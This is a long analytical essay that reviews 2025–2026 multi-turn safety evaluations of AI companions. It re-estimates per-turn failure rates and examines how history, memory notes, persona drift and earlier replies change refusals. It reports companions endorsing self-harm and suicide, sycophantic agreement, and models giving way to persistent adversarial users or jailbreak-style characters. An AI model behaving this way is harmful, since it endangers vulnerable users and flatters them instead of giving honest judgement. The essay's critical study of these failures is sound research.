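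### Two measures of failure

One simple measure of failure is the share of conversations that contain at least one harmful reply. As a set of conversations continues, this share can only stay level or rise, because a good reply doesn't remove an earlier harmful one. It can rise even if the chance of a harmful reply is the same at every turn (one user message and the reply to it).

The other measure is the per-turn failure rate, which is the chance that a given reply is harmful among conversations that have had no harmful reply so far. Statisticians call it a discrete-time hazard. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to factual questions, to estimate how long a model that starts with the right answer keeps to it under repeated challenges. If hₜ is the rate at turn t, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply after n turns is

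F(n) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Suppose a companion has a constant 0.1% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn. About 1% of its conversations will contain a harmful reply after 10 turns, and about 63% will after 1,000. Users in long relationships are therefore in far more danger even though the model is as likely to object at turn 1,000 as at turn 1, and this should worry anyone who runs such an app. But the argument that long relationships defeat safety training is right only if the per-turn rate rises.

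Even a rising rate would not be proof of erosion, because the user's messages may have become harder to answer well.

### Ten models over seven turns

CompanionEval, a test that Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, reports results at several conversation lengths. It covers 13 categories of harm, including self-harm, manipulation and infidelity, divided into 135 specific behaviours. For each category, the researchers wrote 100 simulated users, each with a matching companion and scenario, for a total of 1,300 settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to stay in character and keep up the pressure whenever the companion deflected or reassured. The model playing the companion received only the character description and the conversation.

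Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then labelled a conversation unsafe if any reply showed the behaviour in question. On a sample of 390 conversations, its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators (κ = 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers ran all the settings on ten models at four conversation lengths, starting afresh each time. On average, 9.80% of conversations were unsafe at one turn, 19.71% at three turns, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven.

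These figures depend heavily on which model plays the user. In a smaller comparison, 5.13% of conversations became unsafe when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.65% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did, and the researchers chose Gemini because it drew out the most failures. "Unsafe" also covers much more than endorsing a harmful plan. For example, a girlfriend character who says she has fallen in love with someone else fails the infidelity test.

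Liao and colleagues also looked at when the unsafe seven-turn conversations first failed. Of these, 16.42% failed at turn 1, 43.56% after turn 3, and 15.92% at turn 6 or 7. The researchers emphasise that 83.58% failed after the first turn and call this a delayed onset, but a steady risk over seven turns would also put most first failures after turn 1. A constant rate of 4.6% per turn would make 28.14% of conversations unsafe by turn 7, and 83.6% of those would first fail after turn 1. It would also put 53% of first failures after turn 3, more than the researchers found.

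Their figures are enough to estimate the per-turn rate at each stage. The estimates below are this reference's own calculation.

| Turns | Share of all first failures | First failures per 100 conversations | Conversations still safe beforehand | Per-turn failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.42% | 4.6 | 100 | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 40.02% | 11.3 | 95.4 | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 27.64% | 7.8 | 84.1 | 4.7% |
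| 6–7 | 15.92% | 4.5 | 76.3 | 3.0% |

For example, of the 95.4 conversations that had not failed at turn 1, 11.3 failed at turn 2 or 3, leaving 84.1. If both turns had the same failure rate h, then (1 − h)² = 84.1 / 95.4, so h is about 6.1%.

The rate of harmful replies at each turn rises a little after the first turn and then falls by half. Over the same seven turns, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply climbs from 4.6% to 28.1%. This cumulative share can therefore rise sixfold even if the model doesn't become steadily more likely to fail as the conversation grows.

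The separate runs at one, three, five and seven turns allow a second estimate that doesn't depend on which turn the judge marked as the failure. It gives per-turn failure rates of about 9.8%, 5.7%, 3.4% and 2.1%, so by this method the rate falls from the start.

The two estimates differ most at turn 1 (4.6% and 9.8%), although the simulated user had the same instructions in both cases. One likely reason is that the judge had to quote at least one unsafe reply, but not necessarily the earliest. If it quoted a blatant reply from turn 4 and not a milder one from turn 1, the failure would be dated to turn 4. The table would then place some failures too late, and the real decline would be steeper than it shows.

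### How erosion could hide behind a falling rate

The average failure rate can fall in later turns even if no individual conversation gets safer, because fragile conversations fail first and drop out of the calculation, leaving mostly robust ones.

Suppose 10 of 100 conversations are fragile, with a 40% chance of failing at every turn. The other 90 are robust, but erosion steadily raises their chance of failing from 1% at turn 1 to 3% at turn 7. The overall failure rate at turn 1 is 4.9%. By turn 7 almost all the fragile conversations have failed, so the rate among the remaining conversations is only 3.2%, even though the risk in each robust conversation has tripled.

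Something like this could be happening in CompanionEval, which pools ten models of very different quality. The mix of models can't be the whole explanation, because in the separate runs all ten have a lower failure rate after turn 3 than in turns 2 and 3. The mix of settings could also matter. It is probably easier for a model to recognise that a request for a suicide method is dangerous than to avoid making a slightly dismissive remark, and each model faced both kinds of setting. Running the same setting hundreds of times with the same model would help separate the two effects.

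CompanionEval therefore doesn't rule out erosion. But people usually cite a rising failure total as evidence of erosion, and here the total rises while the per-turn failure rate falls.

### When the user asks the hard question

CompanionEval's scenarios put the difficult request in the user's first message, so a weak model could fail immediately. Other tests build up to it. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 50 simulated psychiatric patients talk to three models for up to 20 turns, and stopped each conversation at the first breach. One patient, a 24-year-old barista, spends the first six rounds on café rushes, tips and trouble with a roommate. A model is unlikely to breach a safety rule while discussing such topics, so the per-turn breach rate in this test would tend to start low and rise even if the model didn't become more prone to failure.

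The researchers compared two kinds of pressure. In one, patients followed a planned escalation whatever the model replied, and the first breach came at turn 9.21 on average. In the other, patients adapted each message to weaknesses in the previous reply, and the first breach came at turn 4.64 on average. Similar shares of conversations eventually failed under both. The patients and models were the same, so the number of turns before a breach is a poor measure of the model on its own. Most of the breaches were unlike those in the suicide cases. The most common was an overconfident promise, such as telling a patient that they would definitely be fine.

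The rate of unsafe replies per turn rose sharply at the second turn and then fell in *TAF-MED* (2026), a test involving users who say they intend to treat themselves medically. Of 4,000 first replies, 26.4% were unsafe. Among the 2,915 conversations that began with a clearly safe reply, 53.7% turned unsafe at the second turn. At the third turn, 224 of the remaining 1,350 (16.6%) did.

The rate of unsafe replies doubled after a single follow-up question, too soon for a relationship to explain much of the increase. Second replies were unsafe 79.9% of the time when the user drew a social comparison, but 21.5% when the user asked about pharmacies or how to get hold of something. The first exchange may have made the model less likely to object, or some of these questions might have drawn an unsafe answer on their own. Asking the same follow-up questions in new conversations would help distinguish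 between these explanations.

A failure rate that falls over seven turns may rise again later. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model chooses each minute whether to eat or keep waiting. Some models gave in mostly during the first two or three minutes. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small also had an early peak, but their rate rose again in minutes 14 to 19. A test that stopped after seven minutes would have missed this second rise, though waiting for food is very different from talking to a suicidal teenager.

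### Fifty-one replies to a hostile user

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested conversations much longer than seven turns. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a hostile user who pursued the request throughout the conversation. They counted depth in messages from both sides, so their greatest depth, 101, is the model's 51st reply. They ran 2,500 conversations at that depth for each model and request.

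A safety classifier labelled every reply. The table gives the share it labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

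These large drops combine how often a model first gives way with how often it recovers, so they don't show the chance of giving way at each reply. Salmani and Lewis kept counting after the first unsafe reply, so a conversation in which the model gave way at its third reply could still add an unsafe reply at its 51st. If a model had a constant 2% chance of giving way at each reply and never recovered, only 36% of its conversations would still be safe by the 51st. That is within the range in the table, even though the model would not have become more likely to give way as the conversation grew.

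Many of the failures in the table probably continue a concession the model made earlier in the conversation. In *TAF-MED*, only about a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third reply. This explanation assumes that models return to safe replies just as rarely in longer conversations.

A constant 2% decline per reply doesn't fit the whole table, however. It would leave 89% of sixth replies safe, but Salmani and Lewis found between 38% and 61%. Most of the decline came early. For Llama's answers to the medical request, the safe share shrank by about 16% per reply up to the sixth and by about 1.5% per reply after that. The decline in CompanionEval also slowed.

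The test does show one real increase in the failure rate per turn. In four of the six rows, every first reply was safe and failures appeared only later, so the rate must have started at roughly zero. Something about the conversation led models to do what they had refused to do at the start.

The hostile user is the most obvious explanation, because each new message was another attempt at the same goal. Some of those attempts might have worked as the first message of a new conversation, in which case the earlier conversation had not weakened the model's safeguards. Salmani and Lewis offer some evidence against this explanation. As conversations went on, the classifier labelled more of the user's messages safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. They think this suggests that the earlier conversation influenced the replies. But they also warn that a harmless-looking message can still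 pursue a harmful goal. Once a model has given half of a harmful answer, for example, the user can request the rest by asking "what comes next?" They state that the experiment doesn't isolate length as the cause.

The users in the real cases were also persistent. According to the complaint in the Raine case, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and Chail kept asking Sarai whether he was mad and whether he could go through with it, though neither resembled a program with a fixed instruction to extract a harmful answer. Salmani and Lewis's conversations contained no companion role and no romance. If persistence alone can make a model stop refusing, a companion might stop refusing for the same reason, and the affection in the transcript might have little to do with it.

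### Replika after forty exchanges of small talk

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested a real product, Replika, with nine simulated users. Eight represented people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and one was an incel, a man from an online subculture that blames women for its members' lack of relationships. Each had a paid account with a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend. The simulated user first built up some history with the companion through 40 exchanges about subjects such as childhood, work and hobbies, then went through nine risky scenarios of about 15 turns each.

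The researchers found that 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, though their breakdown by type of user adds up to 14.2%. Replika mostly failed by being supportive. When a user stated an intention to do something risky, 71.8% of Replika's supportive or mirroring replies were harmful. Replika promised to support one user in sticking to a plan to eat nothing the next day, which counts as an endorsement by the standard applied to Sarai.

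The rate of harmful replies was 31.2% in the scenario about violent fantasies. This is a very rough estimate, since it comes from a single simulated user and would match 5 harmful replies out of 16. One of these replies told the man that he seemed to have found certainty in his belief about women, which agrees with the belief but doesn't approve of violence. The rate was 6.2% for passive thoughts of suicide, such as a user wondering whether anyone would miss them, and zero for active ones. Replika handled suicide better than violence, as Sarai had in 2021.

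Every account went through the 40 friendly exchanges before the scenarios, so we can't tell whether they affected the 31.2% figure. Replika might have given the same replies on a new account. Juneja and Lomidze added this warm-up because, they write, companion apps often behave differently once an account has some history. They may be right, and a second set of accounts that went straight to the scenarios would have tested this.

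A third set of accounts, starting as ordinary friends, would be needed to show the effect of romance. The boyfriend or girlfriend setting made the relationship romantic from the first message, so comparing new and warmed-up accounts would show only the effect of history.

Comparing early and late scenarios doesn't answer the question either, because the later ones came after more conversation but also covered different topics. Each user first went through the scenarios written for their own condition, then general ones about matters such as infidelity and bank details.

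The researchers repeated the procedure on Character.AI with the same simulated users and warm-up. There, 35.7% of replies were harmful, more than double the earlier rate.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which covers harms including suicide and homicide, removes one source of variation from tests like these by using user messages written in advance. Every model receives the same messages in the same order, and a classifier judges each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so a bad reply at turn 3 can't affect the score for turn 4. Unlike a real user, though, a fixed script can't respond to what the companion writes.

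### Seven turns and seven months

All of these conversations are short compared with the relationships in the documented cases. CompanionEval stops at seven turns. Each Replika account in Juneja and Lomidze's study produced 186 exchanges. Chail and Sarai exchanged about 230 messages a day, so Salmani and Lewis's longest conversations would cover less than half a day. Pierre talked to Eliza for six weeks, Sewell used Character.AI for ten months, and Adam had been using ChatGPT for about seven months when he died.

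Comparing durations somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a model receives only what fits in its prompt. Among the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied, the median conversation had 14 messages, or seven turns. On Xoul.AI, a free user's prompt holds at most 50 recent messages. On an app like that, a conversation of 51 replies is already longer than what the model would receive word for word.

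Stored memories are a more serious omission. A simulated user who starts from nothing has no notes saved from earlier months, such as "she is my wife" or "he trusts only me". The simulated users also don't change much. After six weeks with Eliza, Pierre was probably writing different messages than at the start, partly because of what Eliza had written to him. Over months, the companion and the user may influence each other, and a seven-turn test is unlikely to capture that.

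The test results can't simply be projected forward, either. If the 3.0% rate at the end of CompanionEval continued, about 97% of conversations would contain a harmful reply after another 100 turns. But that forecast assumes the user applies pressure in every message, and almost nobody does that for months.

### Tests that span many sessions

A few researchers have simulated longer relationships. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 432 simulations, each covering 30 days with up to seven turns a day. The simulated users were children, teenagers and young adults, and their state of mind changed from day to day depending on what had happened. After each day a program condensed the conversation into notes, and the next morning it added the three most relevant notes to the companion's prompt. Companion apps work much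 more like this than like one long conversation.

GPT-4.1 scored each day from 0 to 4, with higher scores for safer behaviour, and a sample of its scores agreed well with those of human experts. Shen and colleagues then tracked the share of relationships whose running average was at least as high as their Day 1 score. By Day 30, this share had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that short tests overestimate long-term safety.

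I don't think this measure supports the conclusion, because it falls even when companions don't get worse. It starts at 100% by definition, since the average on Day 1 is the Day 1 score. Suppose a companion is always equally likely to score 3 or 4 on any given day. Half of the relationships start with a 3, and their average can never drop below that. The other half start with a 4, and their average drops below 4 as soon as they score a 3. The share of relationships whose average is still at least their Day 1 score is therefore 75% on Day 2, 62.5% on Day 3, and practically 50% by Day 30.

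That curve drops quickly and then levels off, much like the ones in the paper, and it ends in the middle of the published range. It levels off because a running average moves less as the days accumulate. Shen and colleagues found that their curve hardly changed after Day 20, and infer that a test needs about 140 turns before its estimate of risk becomes stable. The curve would also level off for a companion whose behaviour stayed the same throughout.

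Some models ended well below 50%. This could reflect real deterioration, or it could mean that they often scored 4 on Day 1 and so had more room to fall. For teenagers in a crisis, the figure on Day 30 was 28%, or 5 of 18 simulated relationships, and the same uncertainty applies. The average score for each day would be much more informative, but the paper's main text doesn't give it.

*InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) uses scripted conversations between an AI system and people who care for a sick or elderly relative. Madad works at GiveCare, a company in that field. Three of the 17 scenarios run for more than 20 turns over three sessions, set weeks or months apart in the story. Four models went through each scenario once, so only 12 conversations cover several sessions.

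The models did badly at recognising a crisis, scoring between 11.8% and 44.8%. On average they detected 36.9% of explicit signals, such as a wish to die, and 13.8% of indirect ones, such as a remark about not knowing how much longer the person could go on. The figure for indirect signals is relevant to users like Sewell, who expressed his intention in the language of a story. But Madad doesn't break these scores down by conversation length, so we can't tell whether the models missed more signals in the third session than in the first.

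A history-swap test would be more direct. A simulated user would state the same plan on Day 1, Day 10 or Day 30 in separate runs of the same relationship. If the companion objected less often on the later days, neither a harder question nor a count of failures that adds up over time could explain the drop.

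## How a shared history could change the reply

A history-swap test can compare the chance that a model objects to a plan in a new conversation with the chance that it objects to the same message after a shared history. If the chance is lower after the history, the test can't show which part of the history caused the drop, because a new conversation lacks all of it: the length, the affection, the role-play, the saved notes and any bad replies the model has already given. To find out whether affection matters, a researcher has to compare an affectionate history with an equally long one about, say, gardening. To find out whether romance lowers that chance more than friendship does, the researcher has to compare a romantic history with an equally long friendly one.

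A shared history could make the model less likely to object to a harmful plan in at least three ways. The model might become more inclined to agree with the user. It might move away from the character its developers trained it to play. Or it might continue the pattern of its earlier replies.

### A test with real histories

Moore and colleagues came close to a history-swap test in *DelusionEval*. They reused chat logs they had collected from people who reported psychological harm, taking 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 users. They then had newer models reply to each user message. Each model received the original transcript up to that point, not its own earlier replies, so its mistakes could not build on one another.

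When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, models failed to discourage self-harm after 41.1% of suicidal messages, up from 30.0% without them.

This is the best evidence so far that a long history weakens refusals, because the users were real and the final messages came from their own chats. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a long history. The short version already included some history, so the 30.0% is not a rate for new conversations. The researchers also excluded from the long version any message with fewer than 350 others before it. If the short version kept those messages, the two percentages cover somewhat different sets, and messages from late in a very long conversation may be harder to answer well.

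Moore and colleagues estimate that each additional 100 messages of conversation history made replies that discourage harm about 4 percentage points less common and relational replies, such as declarations of romantic interest, about 6 points more common. They found no clear effect on replies that encourage harm or help with it. Longer histories therefore mostly made models less likely to object to harm, which is dangerous but different from endorsing it.

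### Agreement

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at US colleges use the study's chatbot for their usual AI queries for two weeks. Each student sent about 90 queries, many on topics such as writing, statistics and travel. The researchers then put ten personal questions to five models, with and without these chats in the prompt. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that they had. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

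The researchers supplied the history in two forms. One was the raw chats, and the other was a memory profile, a summary that a model had extracted from those chats. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with raw chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
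| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points, so a memory profile raised Gemini's rate from 30% to roughly 75%. In three of the five models, a short summary of the two-week history had a much larger effect than the history itself. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise mattered more than what the profile contained. They measured how well two of the models had inferred the student's personality and found that it made no significant difference.

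Filling the prompt with conversations about facts and writing tasks that had nothing to do with the student could also raise sycophancy. The rate rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. A user would therefore not need a relationship with these models to get more agreement from them.

*Recalling Too Well*, a later study by Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), helps explain why memory has such a large effect. The researchers simulated short conversations in which a user defends a mistaken moral view. They then asked a model a question it would get wrong if it adopted that view, and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer for the user's. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 1.0% with no history, 5.7% with the whole conversation in the prompt, and 41.2% when Mem0, a commercial memory system, had turned the conversation into notes.

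The notes tended to record what the user believed but omit what the assistant had answered. With Mem0, the rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the mistaken view and 42.1% when it had criticised it, so criticism made little difference. The rate fell to 6.9% if the user had retracted the view. Another system, Zep, kept more of the assistant's side, and criticism lowered its rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

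The notes an app saves from past conversations could affect whether a companion objects to a harmful belief. Suppose a man writes that his family would be better off without him, and the companion spends an hour arguing against this. If the app then saves a note that he feels like a burden to his family, the next day's prompt contains his belief but not the argument against it, so the companion would have less reason to object despite its longer history with him.

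Bensal and colleagues also tested Jain's suspicion about instructions by changing the notes and the memory system's prompt separately. On the moral questions, using notes multiplied sycophancy by about 1.55 on average, and using the memory system's prompt multiplied it by about 1.31.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *OP-Bench*. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the prompt as it writes, and found that saved memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length.

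The largest of these comparisons found a smaller effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 3,298 messages to 14 models after different histories and counted the replies that agreed when they should have pushed back. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such replies by 6.97 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so developers can influence this a good deal.

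Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of personal content separately from that of length. About 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, whereas the same amount of conversation with a simulated person raised it by about 2, even when the person now asking was someone else. This conflicts with Jain's result for unrelated chats, but Bhattacharjee's study covers more models, so I would guess that personal conversation matters more than length for this kind of agreement. None of these studies compares a romantic history with an equally long friendly one, so they don't show whether intimacy increases the effect.

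The profile's effect was also smaller when more conversation separated it from the reply. With 32,000 tokens of the user's own conversation in between, the profile added only 1.82 points to the conversation's own effect. Companion apps often place stored memories before the recent messages, so the 1.82-point figure may be a better guide to them than the 6.97.

Some newer assistants decide what to save about a user. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 16 models chat with a user who made a questionable claim, then opened a new session. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the model had saved it in a note and 35.6% where it had not. This gap may overstate the note's effect, because a model that found a claim convincing may have been more likely both to save it and to rely on it. But when the researchers firmly told one model not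 to save such claims, its failure rate fell to that of runs without a note. In 38.8% of runs, the note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had. GPT-6-Sol, the newest OpenAI model tested, failed in 13% to 15% of runs, compared with 53% to 71% for GPT-5.5.

The main problem with the agreement route is that a model may agree with a user about ordinary advice without approving a killing. Jain's scenarios were about things like eating habits and travel. Developers train models specifically to object to suicide and violence, and probably put much less effort into making them criticise a student who was rude to a friend, so a model could become less critical of rudeness while still objecting to murder. In *DelusionEval*, extra history made models less likely to discourage harm but had no clear effect on sycophancy, so the two don't necessarily change together.

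This kind of sycophancy is more directly relevant to the beliefs behind a plan than to the plan itself. Chail asked Sarai whether he was mad, and Sarai said he was not. That exchange is close to what Jain measured, because Chail asked for a judgement of himself and received a flattering one.

### Character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues found a way to measure persona drift, a model's movement away from its assistant character, from inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that separates the assistant from other characters. They worked with three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and proceeded as follows:

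1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each, they wrote five instructions telling the model to play it, and had the model answer 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
2. Another model checked which replies really played the role. The researchers averaged the activations over those replies.
3. They did the same for replies in which the model answered as itself.
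4. They subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the assistant.

The result is a direction v, the Assistant Axis. If h stands for the average activations of a new reply, its position on the axis is

position = h · v

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high value means that the model is working much as it does when it plays the assistant, and a low value that it is working more as it does when it plays someone else.

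To see what moves a model along the axis, the researchers had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the replies near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations, in which the user worked through emotional problems, moved all three tested models away from that end, as did philosophical conversations about the model's own nature. The simulated users were not trying to get the model to break its rules. People often bring emotional problems to companions, so a companion may receive daily messages of the kind that causes drift.

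Drift can cause harm if some of the other characters are less careful than the assistant. The researchers tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, Qwen took on one of the 275 roles and answered an innocent question. In the second turn, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often its second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

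That correlation is moderate. Position accounts for between 15% and 27% of the variation, which is the correlation squared. Much of the rest may depend on which character the model has become. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Likewise, a devoted companion who would be horrified by the user's death might be just as far from the assistant as one who would welcome it.

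The study also found that assigning a model a role can make it much more likely to give harmful answers, even without any shared history. When the researchers asked three models harmful questions directly, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the answers were harmful. That rose to between 65.3% and 88.5% when they first told the models to play a character likely to comply. These characters came from a set designed to defeat safety training, so an ordinary girlfriend or boyfriend character would presumably have a smaller effect. Still, an app can assign a character likely to comply before the user's first message, and that companion could go along with harmful plans from the first day.

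One simulated conversation with Llama 3.3 70B closely resembles the documented cases. The user grew attached to the model. Llama was careful at first and described its job as providing assistance, but later told the user that it had never interacted with anyone like them. Its position on the axis slowly moved away from the assistant end. Late in the conversation, the user no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and wrote of leaving the world behind. Llama approved, telling the user they were "leaving behind the pain, the suffering, and the heartache of the real world". When the researchers replayed the user's messages and used activation capping to hold the model near the assistant end, it recognised serious distress.

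An ordinary reader would take Llama's reply as endorsing suicide, and the replay suggests that drift helped cause that reply. But the researchers chose this single conversation as an illustration, and the user described the plan in coded language. They don't report how Llama would have replied to the same words in a new conversation, where it might have interpreted them as a wish to live in the woods.

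Lu and colleagues found evidence against the idea that each affectionate exchange pushes the model a little further and that these pushes add up, although the falling line in the Llama conversation could suggest this. Across 15,000 user messages, they used the content of the latest message to predict where the model's next reply would lie on the axis and how far it would move from the previous reply. R², the share of the variation that the prediction captures, was 0.53 to 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the movement.

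The latest message seems largely to reset the model's position rather than add to the effects of earlier messages. If those effects added up, the results should be roughly reversed. An emotional message would predict the model's movement better than its position, because the position would also depend on all the earlier messages. A model in a long emotional conversation may stay far from the assistant simply because the user keeps sending emotional messages.

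This evidence is good but not decisive. The messages came from coding, writing, therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whose average positions differ a lot. Someone who read a message about grief could tell that it came from a therapy-like conversation, and from that alone could make a fair guess at the model's position, even if the model had got there gradually. Repeating the analysis within the therapy-like conversations would remove this problem. The latest message also depends partly on the history, as the researchers point out, because a user who has been drawn into a romance writes different things from one who has not.

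A second demonstration also suggests that the latest messages matter. The researchers told Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information, and it complied with unethical requests. The user then asked for several practical explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and Qwen's position returned to the normal range. When the user next asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts.

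If the same holds for companions, an intimate message could change the model's reply on any day, even without months of earlier conversation. A long relationship would matter mainly because it changes what the user writes. A history-swap test keeps the last message fixed, so most of the relationship's effect would disappear in that test.

These findings all come from simulated users and non-frontier models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Drift may work differently in the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

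### Consistency with earlier replies

The text that a model continues includes its own earlier replies. If the companion in the transcript has already helped with three small steps of a plan, the most natural continuation is for it to help with the fourth. The model only needs to have learned that characters tend to keep behaving as they have before, so this can happen even if it hasn't grown fond of the user.

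*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency by giving models long runs of related questions, including harmful requests from two published collections. Three open models refused a harmful request about 90% of the time when they had refused the previous one, but only about a third of the time when they had complied with it.

Those numbers exaggerate the effect of the earlier reply, because the researchers had placed similar requests next to each other. A model may refuse twice in a row because both requests are about bombs. So they ran a second experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, in which they kept the request the same and varied whether the model had refused the one before. The effect of a previous refusal is the gap between two chances of refusing, which can be worked out from how often the model repeats itself:

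gap = P(refuse | refused before) − P(refuse | complied before)
= P(refuse | refused before) + P(comply | complied before) − 1

In the first experiment, the gap was 57 percentage points on one collection of requests and 59 on the other. In the second, which held the request fixed, the gaps were 17 and 5. The second experiment covered only one of the three models, but it suggests that most of the apparent persistence came from the requests, although a modest effect remained.

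Two further results limit how far this route can explain the companion cases. The most recent reply had much more influence than earlier ones, and the carry-over largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topics no longer matched. A month of "I love you too" is therefore a weak precedent for approving a suicide, compared with a recent concession about suicide itself. The Raines' complaint alleges that ChatGPT made such concessions, giving Adam information about methods in January, before it approved his timetable in April.

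A model's consistency with its earlier replies can also protect the user. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), eight models complied with identical, ambiguous cybersecurity requests 75.3% of the time with no history, 81.0% after a made-up transcript in which they had accepted an earlier request, and 57.8% after one in which they had refused. The earlier refusal made more difference than the earlier acceptance. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a simulated conversation in which a model that had once urged a deluded user to get help kept doing so, more and more urgently, as the delusion grew. Objecting firmly the first time a user mentions dying may make a companion more likely to object again, as long as the first objection stays in the prompt.

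In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), an assistant's earlier harmful answers led to similar answers on new questions in at most 4.8% of cases, unless the user also asked the model to continue in the same manner. Role-play might have the same effect as that request, because staying in character means continuing in the same manner. This is only a guess, and testing it would require comparing the effects of the same harmful answers inside and outside a story.

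Moore and colleagues used real conversations to estimate the effect of extra history, controlling for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour in question. Models still became less likely to discourage harm as the history grew, so consistency with their earlier replies can't fully explain the decline.

### A toy model of slow accumulation

It helps to work out what we would see if small pushes did add up. The following toy model uses invented numbers. Suppose that everything in the prompt counts as evidence about which of two characters is speaking, one who would object to the user's plan or one who would go along with it. At the start, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the character who objects. Each affirming turn then divides those odds by 1.2. After n turns,

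odds of an objection = 1000 / 1.2ⁿ

The odds are about even after 38 turns, because 1.2³⁸ is roughly 1,000. Suppose a plainly stated plan strongly reminds the assistant how it should behave and multiplies the odds of an objection by 50. Even odds then require 1.2ⁿ to reach 50,000, which takes 60 turns. The table shows the resulting chance of an objection, assuming a coded plan provides no reminder.

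| Affirming turns so far | Objects to a coded plan | Objects to a plain plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 40.5% | 97.1% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 47.0% |
| 80 | under 0.1% | 2.3% |

Under accumulation, a model would look safe for a long time and then fail quite suddenly. After seven turns, the length of the longest CompanionEval conversations, it would still object to a coded plan 99.6% of the time, so a short test would miss the problem. After 40 turns, it would object to nearly all plainly stated plans but fewer than half of the coded ones. Sewell's companion behaved somewhat like this, though it could have done so without accumulation if it never recognised what "come home" meant.

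The size of the prompt would matter too. On Xoul.AI, a free user's prompt holds at most 50 recent messages, or 25 turns. However long the relationship had lasted, those turns alone could not bring the odds of an objection below about 10 to 1. A paying user's prompt can hold up to 185 messages, which is more than 60 turns.

The toy model and the axis study differ on what happens when the subject changes. In the toy model, an old affectionate message counts as much as a new one until it drops out of the prompt. If a user spent 60 turns on romance and then asked for help with a spreadsheet, the companion would still have an even chance of going along with a plainly stated harmful plan afterwards. In the axis study, a few practical questions brought Qwen most of the way back to its starting position. If the latest message largely sets the model's position, the sixtieth affectionate message does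 little more damage than the first, so no number of them would produce an even chance of agreement.

*DelusionEval* suggests some accumulation, since models objected less when more old messages came first. But the effect per turn is far smaller than in the toy model. The odds that the models discouraged self-harm were about 2.3 to 1 without the 350 extra messages and 1.4 to 1 with them. Spread evenly over roughly 175 turns, that drop is a factor of about 1.003 per turn. At that rate, a model that started at 1,000 to 1 would need about 2,500 turns to reach even odds, more than many companion apps could fit into a prompt.

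The models in *DelusionEval* did not start anywhere near 1,000 to 1, however, so many of their failures did not need the extra history.

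## Can safety training survive a long history?

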